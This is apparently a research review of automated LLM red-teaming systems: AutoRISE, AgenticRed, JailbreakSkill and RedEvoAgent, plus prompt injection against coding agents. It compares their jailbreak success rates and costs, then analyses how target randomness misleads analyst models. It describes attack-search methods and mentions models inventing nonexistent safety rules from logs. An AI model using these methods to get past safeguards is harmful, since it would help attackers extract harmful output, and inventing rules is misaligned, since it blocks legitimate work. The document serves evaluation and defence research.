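The best round with templates was almost as good as the best round with free editing, but the template version couldn't sustain that performance. With each new template, the messages differed from earlier ones for a round or two, then began to resemble them again. With free editing, the agent could combine techniques in code and choose a different technique for each category of harm.

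Each version had only one run, and the first column shows roughly how noisy a round is. The program, the target and the nine techniques were the same in all three first rounds, yet the success rate ranged from 17 to 30%. The numbers-only version also ran its last 13 rounds unchanged, and its rate moved between 36 and 55%. Averaging over 13 rounds removes much of this noise, so the three programs probably did differ in strength by the end. But a single run can't show how much of the difference came from the freedom to edit and how much from the path the agent happened to take, since a second run with templates might have found a better set, or one with free editing might have got stuck. Gautam and colleagues call the gain causal, but three single runs can't establish that.

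Two other details make the 15-point gap between templates and free editing hard to interpret. In round two, the free-editing agent added five code-based techniques from AutoRISE's earlier runs, rather than discovering them within its 30 rounds, and its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. One of those earlier runs had included GPT-4.1 as a target. The numbers-only agent was also allowed to use knowledge from earlier runs, but it couldn't add code-based techniques to the program.

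The free-editing agent also had more control over which attacks it attempted. The first two dozen attempts in a round succeeded more than 90% of the time and later ones only about half the time, so the agent cut its rounds to three minutes. Later it made fewer attempts in categories where it rarely succeeded. Both edits can raise the share of successful attempts without making any single attack stronger. The coverage terms in the score limit this effect, but the success rates in the table don't include those terms.

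The hypotheses the agents wrote in their notebooks weren't always good. In the numbers-only run, the agent credited a rise in its success rate to making more attempts per round. More attempts should produce more successes, but they don't by themselves raise the *share* that succeed, and in the free-editing run the agent drew the opposite lesson about the same target. The numbers-only agent also gave more weight to a technique that had worked three times out of three, but it then failed twelve times in a row. The agent noted that it could learn nothing from fewer than five attempts.

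A different kind of attack provides cleaner evidence for part of the claim. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent rewrites algorithms that use the target's internal calculations to search for strings of tokens. The score is a loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce a chosen output, and it doesn't depend on a judge or on one sampled reply. The paper compares the agent with Optuna, a standard tool for tuning numerical settings, which got 100 trials on each of 25 existing algorithms. The agent beat Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss ten times lower.

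In a separate test against a safety filter, *Claudini* reports two independent runs, which produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing algorithm. The two algorithms were quite different, so the success doesn't seem to depend on one lucky idea. Together with AutoRISE's results, this is good evidence that rewriting code improves attacks more than tuning numbers does. These results don't show whether rewriting code beats a growing library of written strategies, because *Claudini* had no such library to compare with.

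Most of the agent's progress in *Claudini* came from recombining published methods, and it did much better when those methods were provided. It reached a loss of 0.12 with more than 30 existing attacks to draw on, compared with 2.12 when it had only one, even though it could search the internet for others.

### What AutoRISE found, and what it cost

AutoRISE's main runs were meant to produce sets of attack messages that developers could use to test other models. The Standard run attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3 for 36 rounds, and the Frontier run attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini for 150 rounds.

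On Standard, the agent hardly needed new techniques. Three of the original nine produced 90% of the successes, and much of the improvement came from changes to the instructions and to how the program chose categories. On Frontier, the original techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2%, and a long series of rewritten templates did little better. The agent took about 100 rounds to write a technique in code that worked repeatedly on GPT-5.4. It later added a different one for o4-mini and a rule that matched each technique to the model it worked on. These two techniques accounted for 97% of the successes on Frontier. This is stronger evidence for letting the agent edit code than the 30-round comparison, because the agent had already tried written templates at length on the same targets.

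From each run, Gautam and colleagues selected 200 successful messages and sent them unchanged to eleven models. Five of the models had played no part in either run. The table shows the share of the 200 messages that succeeded on a single try, averaged over three repetitions.

| Held-out model | Standard | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% |
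| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% |

AutoRISE's headline gain of 17 points is measured against the strongest competing set of messages, which averaged 23.0%. Much of that gain depends on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of a model that Standard had trained on. Without that model, Standard averages 28.0% and the competitor 19.5%. Frontier's results are more even, and its average falls only to 33.8%. Messages that worked on difficult targets seem to carry over better to unrelated models, though GPT-5.2 resisted both sets.

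The comparison also favours AutoRISE in some ways. Several of the competing sets are lists of harmful requests with no attack technique applied. AutoDAN-Turbo made two passes at each request in this comparison, instead of the 150 its designers had allowed, because the full procedure would have taken too long. The sets also cover different requests, so some may contain requests that models refuse less often.

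The two runs together took about 15 hours and cost $116. The Standard run made 1,341 attempts and succeeded in 579, at about 7 cents per success. The Frontier run made 5,097 attempts and succeeded in 258, at about 29 cents per success. The judges accounted for more than half of the cost in both runs because three models read every exchange. The cost breakdown omits the coding agent, so the true total is higher, but it would still be affordable for a small team.

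### Writing a whole new system each time

AutoRISE's agent keeps editing one program. In *AgenticRed*, a model (GPT-5) writes a complete attack system from scratch in every round (called a generation). It draws on an archive of the code and success rate of each earlier system, starting with two human-designed ones. It therefore learns mainly from which designs did well, whereas AutoRISE's agent gets a detailed account of where its attacks failed.

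In each generation, the model writes three candidates, and the program tries each on 16 harmful requests. If a candidate crashes, the model gets the error message and a chance to fix it. The program then tests the candidate with the highest success rate on 50 requests and adds it to the archive with its result. The candidate doesn't have to beat the previous generation to be added, so a weak design can still serve as an example for later ones.

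After ten generations, the best systems succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. In the same comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 36%, 62% and 83%. These targets are small and old, but the best systems also worked on larger models they had never attacked during development, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

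These success rates are per request, and each request can take many attempts. The finished systems query the target and the judge during the attack and stop when the judge reports a success. The system that reached 100% on GPT-5.1 averaged 94 queries per success on that model and 736 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Another system from the same project used 52 queries per success on GPT-5.1 but succeeded on only 70% of requests.

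A system that searches until the judge accepts a reply will also find replies that the judge accepts by mistake. Five people reviewed 200 replies, and the judge agreed with their majority on 88.5% of them. But of the 52 replies that the people considered failures, the judge had accepted 13. A second scoring method, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is from 0 to 1, gave the systems an average of 0.58 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The systems therefore do outperform older methods, but a 96% success rate overstates how useful the typical reply was to an attacker.

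Although the model was free to design anything, its designs varied little. Across ten generations against Llama-2-7B, every system used attack templates and methods for mixing and mutating messages. When the archive began without the stronger of its two human designs, progress stopped after the second generation. *Claudini* similarly found that coding agents are good at extending a strong starting collection of published methods but much less good at replacing it. Progress was also much weaker when DeepSeek-R1 designed the systems instead of GPT-5. A run of ten generations cost between $500 and $1,000, mostly for computing time.

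### Revising one skill at a time

Rewriting a whole program makes it hard to tell which part of a change helped. JailbreakSkill, by Wen and colleagues, splits the attacker's knowledge into separate skills. Each skill is a small folder with instructions for rewriting a request in a certain way, a note on when to use it and sometimes a script. The analyst can add or revise one skill without changing the others.

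The system starts with 16 skills taken from published attacks. In the first stage, it tries up to ten of them on each request, starting with those that have scored well on the same type of harm. Averaged over eight targets, this stage succeeded on 72.0% of the requests in AdvBench (a set of 520 harmful requests) and 68.1% of those in HarmBench, compared with 63.9% and 60.7% when the system chose skills at random.

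The analyst starts only after the first stage ends, and it works on the requests for which every attack has failed. For each type of harm, it receives up to five of these requests and up to five failed attempts with each skill, including the target's replies and scores. It has to identify the failure these attempts have in common. The target may have recognised the harmful aim and refused, for example, or the skill may have disguised the request so thoroughly that the target answered a harmless question instead.

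The analyst then refines an existing skill, combines two skills, or discovers a new one. If two discoveries in a row bring no improvement, the program makes the analyst refine or combine instead. In the garden shop example, the skill "start with the surroundings" might draw out details about the lawnmower's price and the discount code but never the secrets themselves. The analyst could refine this skill by adding a follow-up question, or combine it with another that is better at getting a direct answer.

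A new skill joins the library if it breaks at least one request that had resisted all earlier attempts. This test is lenient, but a weak skill does less damage than a weak edit to a single program because the older skills remain available.

Wen and colleagues tested this second stage on five targets. On AdvBench, the share of requests on which the attack succeeded rose from 56.7% to 74.2%. On HarmBench, it rose from 54.5% to 67.9%. However, the first figure in each pair is for a limit of ten calls to the target per request and the second is for a limit of thirty, so some of the rise comes from the extra attempts. The table shows the paper's results for older methods at both limits, averaged over the same five targets. TAP explores a branching tree of rewordings, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario.

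| Method | AdvBench, 10 calls | AdvBench, 30 calls | HarmBench, 10 calls | HarmBench, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |

TAP, ReNeLLM and PAIR carry nothing over from one request to the next, yet they gained 10 to 18 points from the extra calls. JailbreakSkill's gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points are in the same range. On average, then, these results don't show that the analyst's new skills did more than further attempts would have.

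GPT-5.4 is the exception. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill's success rate against it rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while the other three methods gained between 9 and 16 points. The original skills rarely worked on this model, and the analyst found something that did. As with Frontier in AutoRISE, the analyst contributed most where the starting techniques had failed.

The new skills also worked on requests that had not been used to create them. Wen and colleagues took the seven skills that had broken the most requests and tried each skill once on each new request. On average, the skills succeeded on 36.2% of requests against the model each came from, 40.6% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% against GLM 5.2. Because there were no repeated attempts, these figures are easier to interpret than the results with thirty calls. Individual results varied widely, though. One skill succeeded 44.4% of the time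 on GPT-5.4, where it originated, and never on GLM 5.2.

### Keeping a single document

*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the analyst the least to revise and the strictest rule for keeping a revision. (Genesis is by a different team.) The attacker runs on GPT-4o mini and has seven tools that transform a message in different ways. It has up to 20 steps to apply them or send the result to the target. The analyst can't change the tools or the code, only a document that the attacker reads before it starts. This document contains advice on which tools to try first and what to do when they fail.

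The targets are AI agents inside Claude Code and Codex, two products that let a model edit files and run commands. The researchers divided their test cases into three parts. The analyst learns from 80 training cases, the program compares versions of the document on 40 validation cases, and the final version faces 280 test cases that had no influence on it. (These numbers are for Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. A second benchmark, AgentHarm, provided 40, 20 and 148.)

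Before the analyst writes anything, the program tries each tool alone on every training case. The analyst receives these success rates along with transcripts of the attacker at work, in batches of eight. Each successful transcript is labelled with the last tool the attacker used before the message that worked. This is meant to avoid a problem with SRTJ, which credits every rule in a winning combination. If an attacker always begins with the same tool, that tool will appear in most of its successes whether or not it helps, and an analyst that only counted appearances would recommend it even more strongly. Crediting the last tool is still a convention, since an earlier tool may have made the last one effective.

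The analyst may make only a few edits per round. The edited document replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the validation cases. After a rejection, the analyst sees the failed version and its score so it doesn't propose the same thing again. The process takes four rounds.

With MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code as the target, an attacker given the document succeeded on 93.2% of the Agent Security Bench test cases, compared with 77.5% without any document and 78.3% with general advice written by people. It also used 1.8 tools per case instead of 3.0. The target was not well defended to begin with, and it carried out 72.5% of the harmful tasks when the researchers simply asked. The best single tool succeeded on 91.8% without an attacker to choose between tools, so in this case the document helped mostly by steering the attacker towards a tool that already worked.

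Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated this experiment with parts of the analyst's evidence missing:

| Evidence available to the analyst | Share of test cases broken |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.2% |
| No labels for the last tool used | 87.5% |
| No transcripts | 85.0% |
| No success rates for individual tools | 76.9% |

Without each tool's success rate, the finished document was no better than having no document. Transcripts helped, but measuring each tool on the same 80 cases helped about twice as much. The analyst in this system works best when it doesn't have to infer from the transcripts which tools are effective.

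The document still helped when the attacker or product changed. When Codex replaced Claude Code, the document raised attack success from 80.8% to 90.5%, close to the 92.8% reached with a document developed for Codex. It also raised the success of two smaller attackers by 5 to 8 points.

Results on AgentHarm, which gives partial credit for harmful tasks, were more mixed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, the average score rose from 34.3 without a document to 74.3 with one, and the best single tool scored 67.9. RedCodeAgent, an earlier system that shows the attacker whole transcripts of similar past successes, scored 37.5. With MiniMax-M2.5, the fourth version of the document passed the strict rule for keeping revisions and replaced the second. It raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the test score from 28.8 to 20.8. Its advice was to keep retrying two tools instead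 of working through all seven, which happened to suit the 20 validation cases better than the 148 test cases.

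## How much do a target's answers vary when the input stays the same?

In one AutoRISE run, the success rate kept changing from round to round even while the attack program stayed the same. Some of this variation came from the new messages the program writes every round, but a target's answers can also vary when the message stays the same. The model samples its answers randomly, the servers that run it don't always round their arithmetic the same way, and the company behind it may change the product. The judge adds variation too if it gives different verdicts on the same reply.

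### Temperature and seeds

The probabilities from which a model samples each token start out as scores, and a setting known as the temperature controls the conversion. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature widens the differences between scores, so the program picks the top-scoring token more often. At zero the formula doesn't work, so the program picks the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding).

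Suppose one word in the garden shop chatbot's reply decides whether it refuses or gives away the discount code, and refusal is four times as likely at a temperature of 1. The attack then works 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds against it rise to 16 to 1, so it works about 6% of the time. It works about 1% of the time at 0.3 and never at zero. Lowering the temperature makes a target more consistent, but not necessarily safer. If this chatbot had been more likely to give away the code than to refuse, a lower temperature would have made the attack more reliable.

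The random picks come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of picks, so a tester who controls it can reproduce a reply, provided the probabilities haven't changed. Someone testing a finished product from outside often can't set the seed or the temperature.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

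The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment.

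These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. On one run, the top two candidates for the next word had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%. On another, they had 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose the second word instead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverged from that point.

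Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, it was below 2 points. Storing numbers with more digits reduced the variation to zero or close to it. Yuan and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab agree that the underlying problem is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order to parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab attributes them to batch size, because the calculations in question give identical results when they run again on identical batches.

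A fixed seed doesn't help because it controls only the random picks, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Servers can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in a later version.

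A target's reply can change in wording without changing the outcome. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models with a known type of attack that disguises requests with unusual characters, and repeated the runs with greedy decoding. Only 12 to 58% of the replies were the same word for word, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0 to 4.3% of cases. When Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero for AutoDAN-Turbo, they probably removed most, but not all, of the variation that affects a judge's verdict.

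### Changes to the product

A deployed chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a second model that takes over for certain requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the company Artificial Analysis tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch, the older Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks. A tester who overlooks such a switch will attribute one model's answers to another. SecurityWeek describes a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 in which, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5.

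Some changes are harder to notice. Anthropic addressed certain child-safety issues mainly by updating the hidden instructions in claude.ai, which can change the replies while the model stays the same. For a narrow set of requests about AI development, the company also planned to alter users' prompts or steer the model without telling them. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

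Technical faults can also look like variation in a target's answers. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. These "refusals" turned out to be error messages from an overloaded service, and the final version withdraws the figure.

Repeated tries don't average out such changes the way they average out random variation, because twenty tries in one afternoon might all reach the same version of the product, and twenty more a week later might reach a different one. A red-teaming system that runs for days could check for such changes by resending a fixed set of old messages in every round.

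### The same reply, a different verdict

The garden shop's judge searches for the discount code, so it always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but a language model acting as judge may give different verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges at temperature 1 agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low self-agreement when the same model judged the same text with the same settings, though newer and larger models were more consistent.

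In a log that contains only verdicts, this looks exactly like a target that changes its answer. To tell the two apart, one has to give the judge the same reply more than once. (A judge that makes the same mistake every time is a separate problem, which repetition won't reveal.)

### Twenty tries at 876 requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, gives the most detailed measurement of how often refusals change. Larsen sent each of 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each reply was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

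Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests changed label at least once in the 20 tries. The table shows the share that changed within the five tries at a single temperature.

| Model | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
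| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

These rates depend on the number of tries. If a request has only two possible labels, and one of them comes up with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of seeing both in $n$ tries is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

A request that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 23% chance of getting at least one in five tries and a 64% chance in twenty. Larsen's figures therefore miss some requests whose label would change with more tries.

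But many of the changes were small. A move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, although many red-teaming systems would record a failed attack both times. The average flip rate over all 20 tries fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as full compliance.

Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent but didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0% of replies, when the temperature was 1. Larsen suggests that some replies at this setting were too incoherent to count as help.

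Larsen also checked how well one try predicts the most common label, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Tries | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

With all the temperatures pooled, a single try matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. A red team needs to know more than the most common label, because that label can be "refusal" even when an attack sometimes works. The imaginary employee's message extracts the discount code one time in five, so a single refusal would count as a correct prediction. Yet an attacker who sent the message five times would have a 67% chance of getting the code. The agreement in the table is also slightly inflated, because each try is one of the five replies that determine the most common label.

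In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one reply complied fully. For these, Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two tries to get a compliant reply. That median includes requests the models complied with most of the time, so it is a poor guide to requests they rarely complied with.

Instability was heavily concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies have the same label. By this standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterwards, so the categories are rough. Still, a model that answers requests for song lyrics inconsistently won't necessarily do the same for requests about weapons. Other requests changed label too: even if all 112 copyright requests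 had done so on every model, between 6 and 17% of the remaining requests must also have changed.

Some of the flips came from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical replies differently. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 643 of the requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one of these sets. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets, so the judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. If the judge was just as inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81, so most of Qwen 2.5's 9.2% flip rate may come from the judge. At higher temperatures, the same rate of judge error would explain a much smaller share of the flips.

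A second check covered the two models whose replies both judges had labelled, and kept only the replies on which the judges agreed. This lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to the judge, because the filter also discards replies that really were borderline.

### Larger models and real attacks

Larsen tested small models with plain requests, without trying to disguise or justify them. A few other experiments more closely resemble automated red teaming.

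Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 safety prompts to four models, including GPT-4o, up to 100 times each. At temperature zero, every model had fewer prompts without a failure after 100 tries than after three. Temperature again had little effect on the average failure rate for three of the models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, failures fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose, but most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish, not harmful answers. These prompts were also plain, whereas *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to the wording of its prompts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one version that avoided a refusal.

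The clearest evidence on repeated attacks against a commercial model comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI, a centre within NIST, planted malicious instructions in data that an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The rate would have stayed at 57% if the agent had been perfectly consistent, and would have risen to nearly 100% if every attack had had a 57% chance on each try. The actual result implies that about a fifth of the attacks failed on every try, while the rest averaged a success rate of roughly 70% per try.

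Consistency can also depend on the environment a model runs in. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attacker changed its wording between attempts, some of that rise comes from better attacks rather than the target's randomness.

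Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates these two kinds of luck. For each of several hundred harmful requests, Biroli created up to 100 variants by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, then collected up to 300 replies to each variant. This measures the *per-attack success probability*, the chance that one fixed attack works on a single try. Biroli models it as

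$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the resistance the target shows to every variant of the request, $\eta$ is the extra resistance it shows to this particular variant, and $T$ is the temperature.

The five open models in the study, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, differed widely. For a typical request to Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, the fitted values imply that half of the variants work less than once in 200 tries, while the best tenth work almost 30% of the time or more. For Gemma 2 9B, nine variants in ten work between about 3 and 7% of the time. Finding the right variant therefore matters most on Llama, where one success is a fairly good sign of a strong attack. Gemma's variants are nearly equal, so a success there is mostly luck. It isn't clear how well this carries over to attacks written in words, but *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar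 split between requests. Over 100 draws per request, some attacks succeeded nearly every time and many others only rarely.

### Conversations branch

You can measure a single message's success probability by sending it repeatedly. A conversation is harder to repeat, because the attacker's second message depends on the target's first reply. Suppose the attacker in the garden shop example opens with a general question about staff codes. Four times out of ten, the chatbot mentions that the codes change monthly, and the attacker's follow-up about this gets the code half the time. Otherwise the attacker tries something else, which works 5% of the time. The strategy's overall chance of success is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 23\%$, but after the first reply, a conversation's chance is either 50% or 5%.

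More generally, let $s$ be a strategy, $m_t$ the attacker's message in turn $t$, $r_t$ the target's reply, and $h_{t-1}$ everything said before that turn. The probability of a particular conversation $c$ with $K$ turns is

$$\Pr(c \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} a(m_t \mid s, h_{t-1})\; q(r_t \mid h_{t-1}, m_t),$$

where $a$ is the attacker's probability of writing that message and $q$ is the target's probability of giving that reply. The attacker is a language model too, so it adds randomness of its own at every turn. The strategy's success rate is the total probability of all the conversations that end in success. Replaying the attacker's old messages word for word wouldn't measure this, since they might respond to things the target hasn't said this time.

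A change of wording that would hardly matter in a single reply has more chances to affect the result of a long task, because many decisions follow it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix software problems. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then used different approaches. An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and some of this variation remained at temperature zero. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications and the least on simple ones.

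Red-teaming studies don't always account for this variation. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal and model. The attacker succeeded in two of the five conversations with Claude and one of the five with each other model, a difference of one conversation. In the attacker's one success against GPT-5.2, the model refused the first message and complied after the attacker presented the request differently. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as evidence that adapting over several turns can succeed where the opening message failed. But the attacker sent that opening message only once, and it might have worked on a second try.

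## How does random variation teach the analyst false lessons?

An attack can fail and then succeed against a non-deterministic target without changing, and an analyst that compares the two results will probably still write down a lesson. When the attack did change between attempts, the change looks like the reason for the success, which is how Owiredu-Ashley read the one success against GPT-5.2.

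### A failure followed by a success

Suppose the attacker sends the same message twice, and each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the other. The chance of seeing a failure and then a success is

$$\Pr(\text{failure, then success}) = (1-p)\,p.$$

The imaginary employee's message gets the discount code one time in five, so two tries produce a failure followed by a success 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. This probability peaks at 25% when $p$ is 0.5, and it is zero only for attacks that always work or never do. Systems that compare pairs, such as AutoDAN-Turbo and RedCoder, would treat the success as an improvement. Their attackers also write new messages each time, so the analyst can always find some difference to credit.

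The share of false lessons depends on how often revisions really help. Suppose the attacker revises messages that work 20% of the time. A tenth of the revisions raise this to 60%, and the rest do nothing. For 1,000 revisions, each tried once after one try of the old version, the expected results are:

| | Real improvements | Empty revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of revisions | 100 | 900 |
| Chance of a failure, then a success | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
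| Lessons extracted | 48 | 144 |

Only 48 of the 192 lessons the analyst extracts come from revisions that helped. Even for those 48, it may attribute the improvement to the wrong feature of the message.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of revisions that help, $p$ the old success probability and $q$ the improved one. The share of true lessons is

$$\frac{\pi(1-p)q}{\pi(1-p)q + (1-\pi)(1-p)p} = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)p}.$$

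The factor $1-p$ cancels out, so in this example the earlier failure gives the analyst no evidence about whether the revision helped. The only evidence is the single success that followed.

The share of lessons that are true depends on $\pi$ and the ratio of $q$ to $p$. If the old messages worked only 1% of the time and good revisions raised this to 60%, 87% of the lessons would be true. But if good revisions raised it from 1% to only 3%, the share would be a quarter again. A well-defended target therefore gives the analyst cleaner evidence only when good revisions raise the success rate by a large factor.

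If the analyst reads only the apparent improvements, it misses evidence in the full log that many of them may be due to chance. An unchanged attack is as likely to succeed and then fail as to fail and then succeed. In the example, 152 revisions would go from success to failure, compared with 192 from failure to success. The difference of 40 comes from the 100 revisions that each raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. It measures how much the revisions helped overall, but doesn't identify which lessons are true.

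### Good strategies that fail once

The reverse error is also common. Of the 100 revisions that really help, 40 fail on their first try. ASTRA would store a warning after each flat refusal, and SIR's analyst would look for a defence that explained the failure, even if the same attack would have worked on the next try.

Most warnings of this kind would still be right. In the example, 720 of the 760 failed revisions, or about 95%, added nothing. But the other 40 were good, and the warnings would also steer the attacker away from these, which make up 40% of the good strategies.

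### Asked for a reason, a model tends to find one

A statistician who saw one failure and one success might say that there was too little evidence to explain the difference. Language models can produce this answer too, but several experiments have found that they often produce an explanation instead.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) uses a test from psychology in which the data show no effect. In one case, 40% of patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40% of those who didn't take it. All three models tested systematically inferred causes that the data didn't support.

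Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave models the logs of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards that would remove the failures, although the logs contained no failures and marked every move as legal. When some games happened to contain repeated moves to the same square, the models switched on a safeguard to enforce a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs. They never did this when the pattern was absent. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15, and two of the five models never made the mistake.

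The wording of the task also mattered. The models stopped inventing failures when Wang and colleagues no longer suggested that the games had gone wrong, or told the models that the list of rules was complete. Many red-teaming analysts receive the opposite kind of instruction. AutoDAN-Turbo tells its analyst that the second attack was stronger and asks for the strategy behind it, which gives the analyst little opportunity to answer that there was none.

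*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the closest test of the whole problem. Each of its 256 scenarios offered two tools for a routine task, along with a log of at least 180 past runs with each tool. One tool had worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. A scripted agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and that run's result before choosing a tool for the next run.

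Across 11 models, the readers chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with this lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. Both groups could see the log, so the lesson added no information about the tools. The lesson raised this rate by 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and by 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, switching is easier to defend, because a recent failure could mean that the tool has broken.

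Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading such a lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Opus 5.5's lessons reads, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". A capable model can therefore recognise bad luck when it knows the usual success rate, but a red-teaming analyst often doesn't know that rate because the attack is new.

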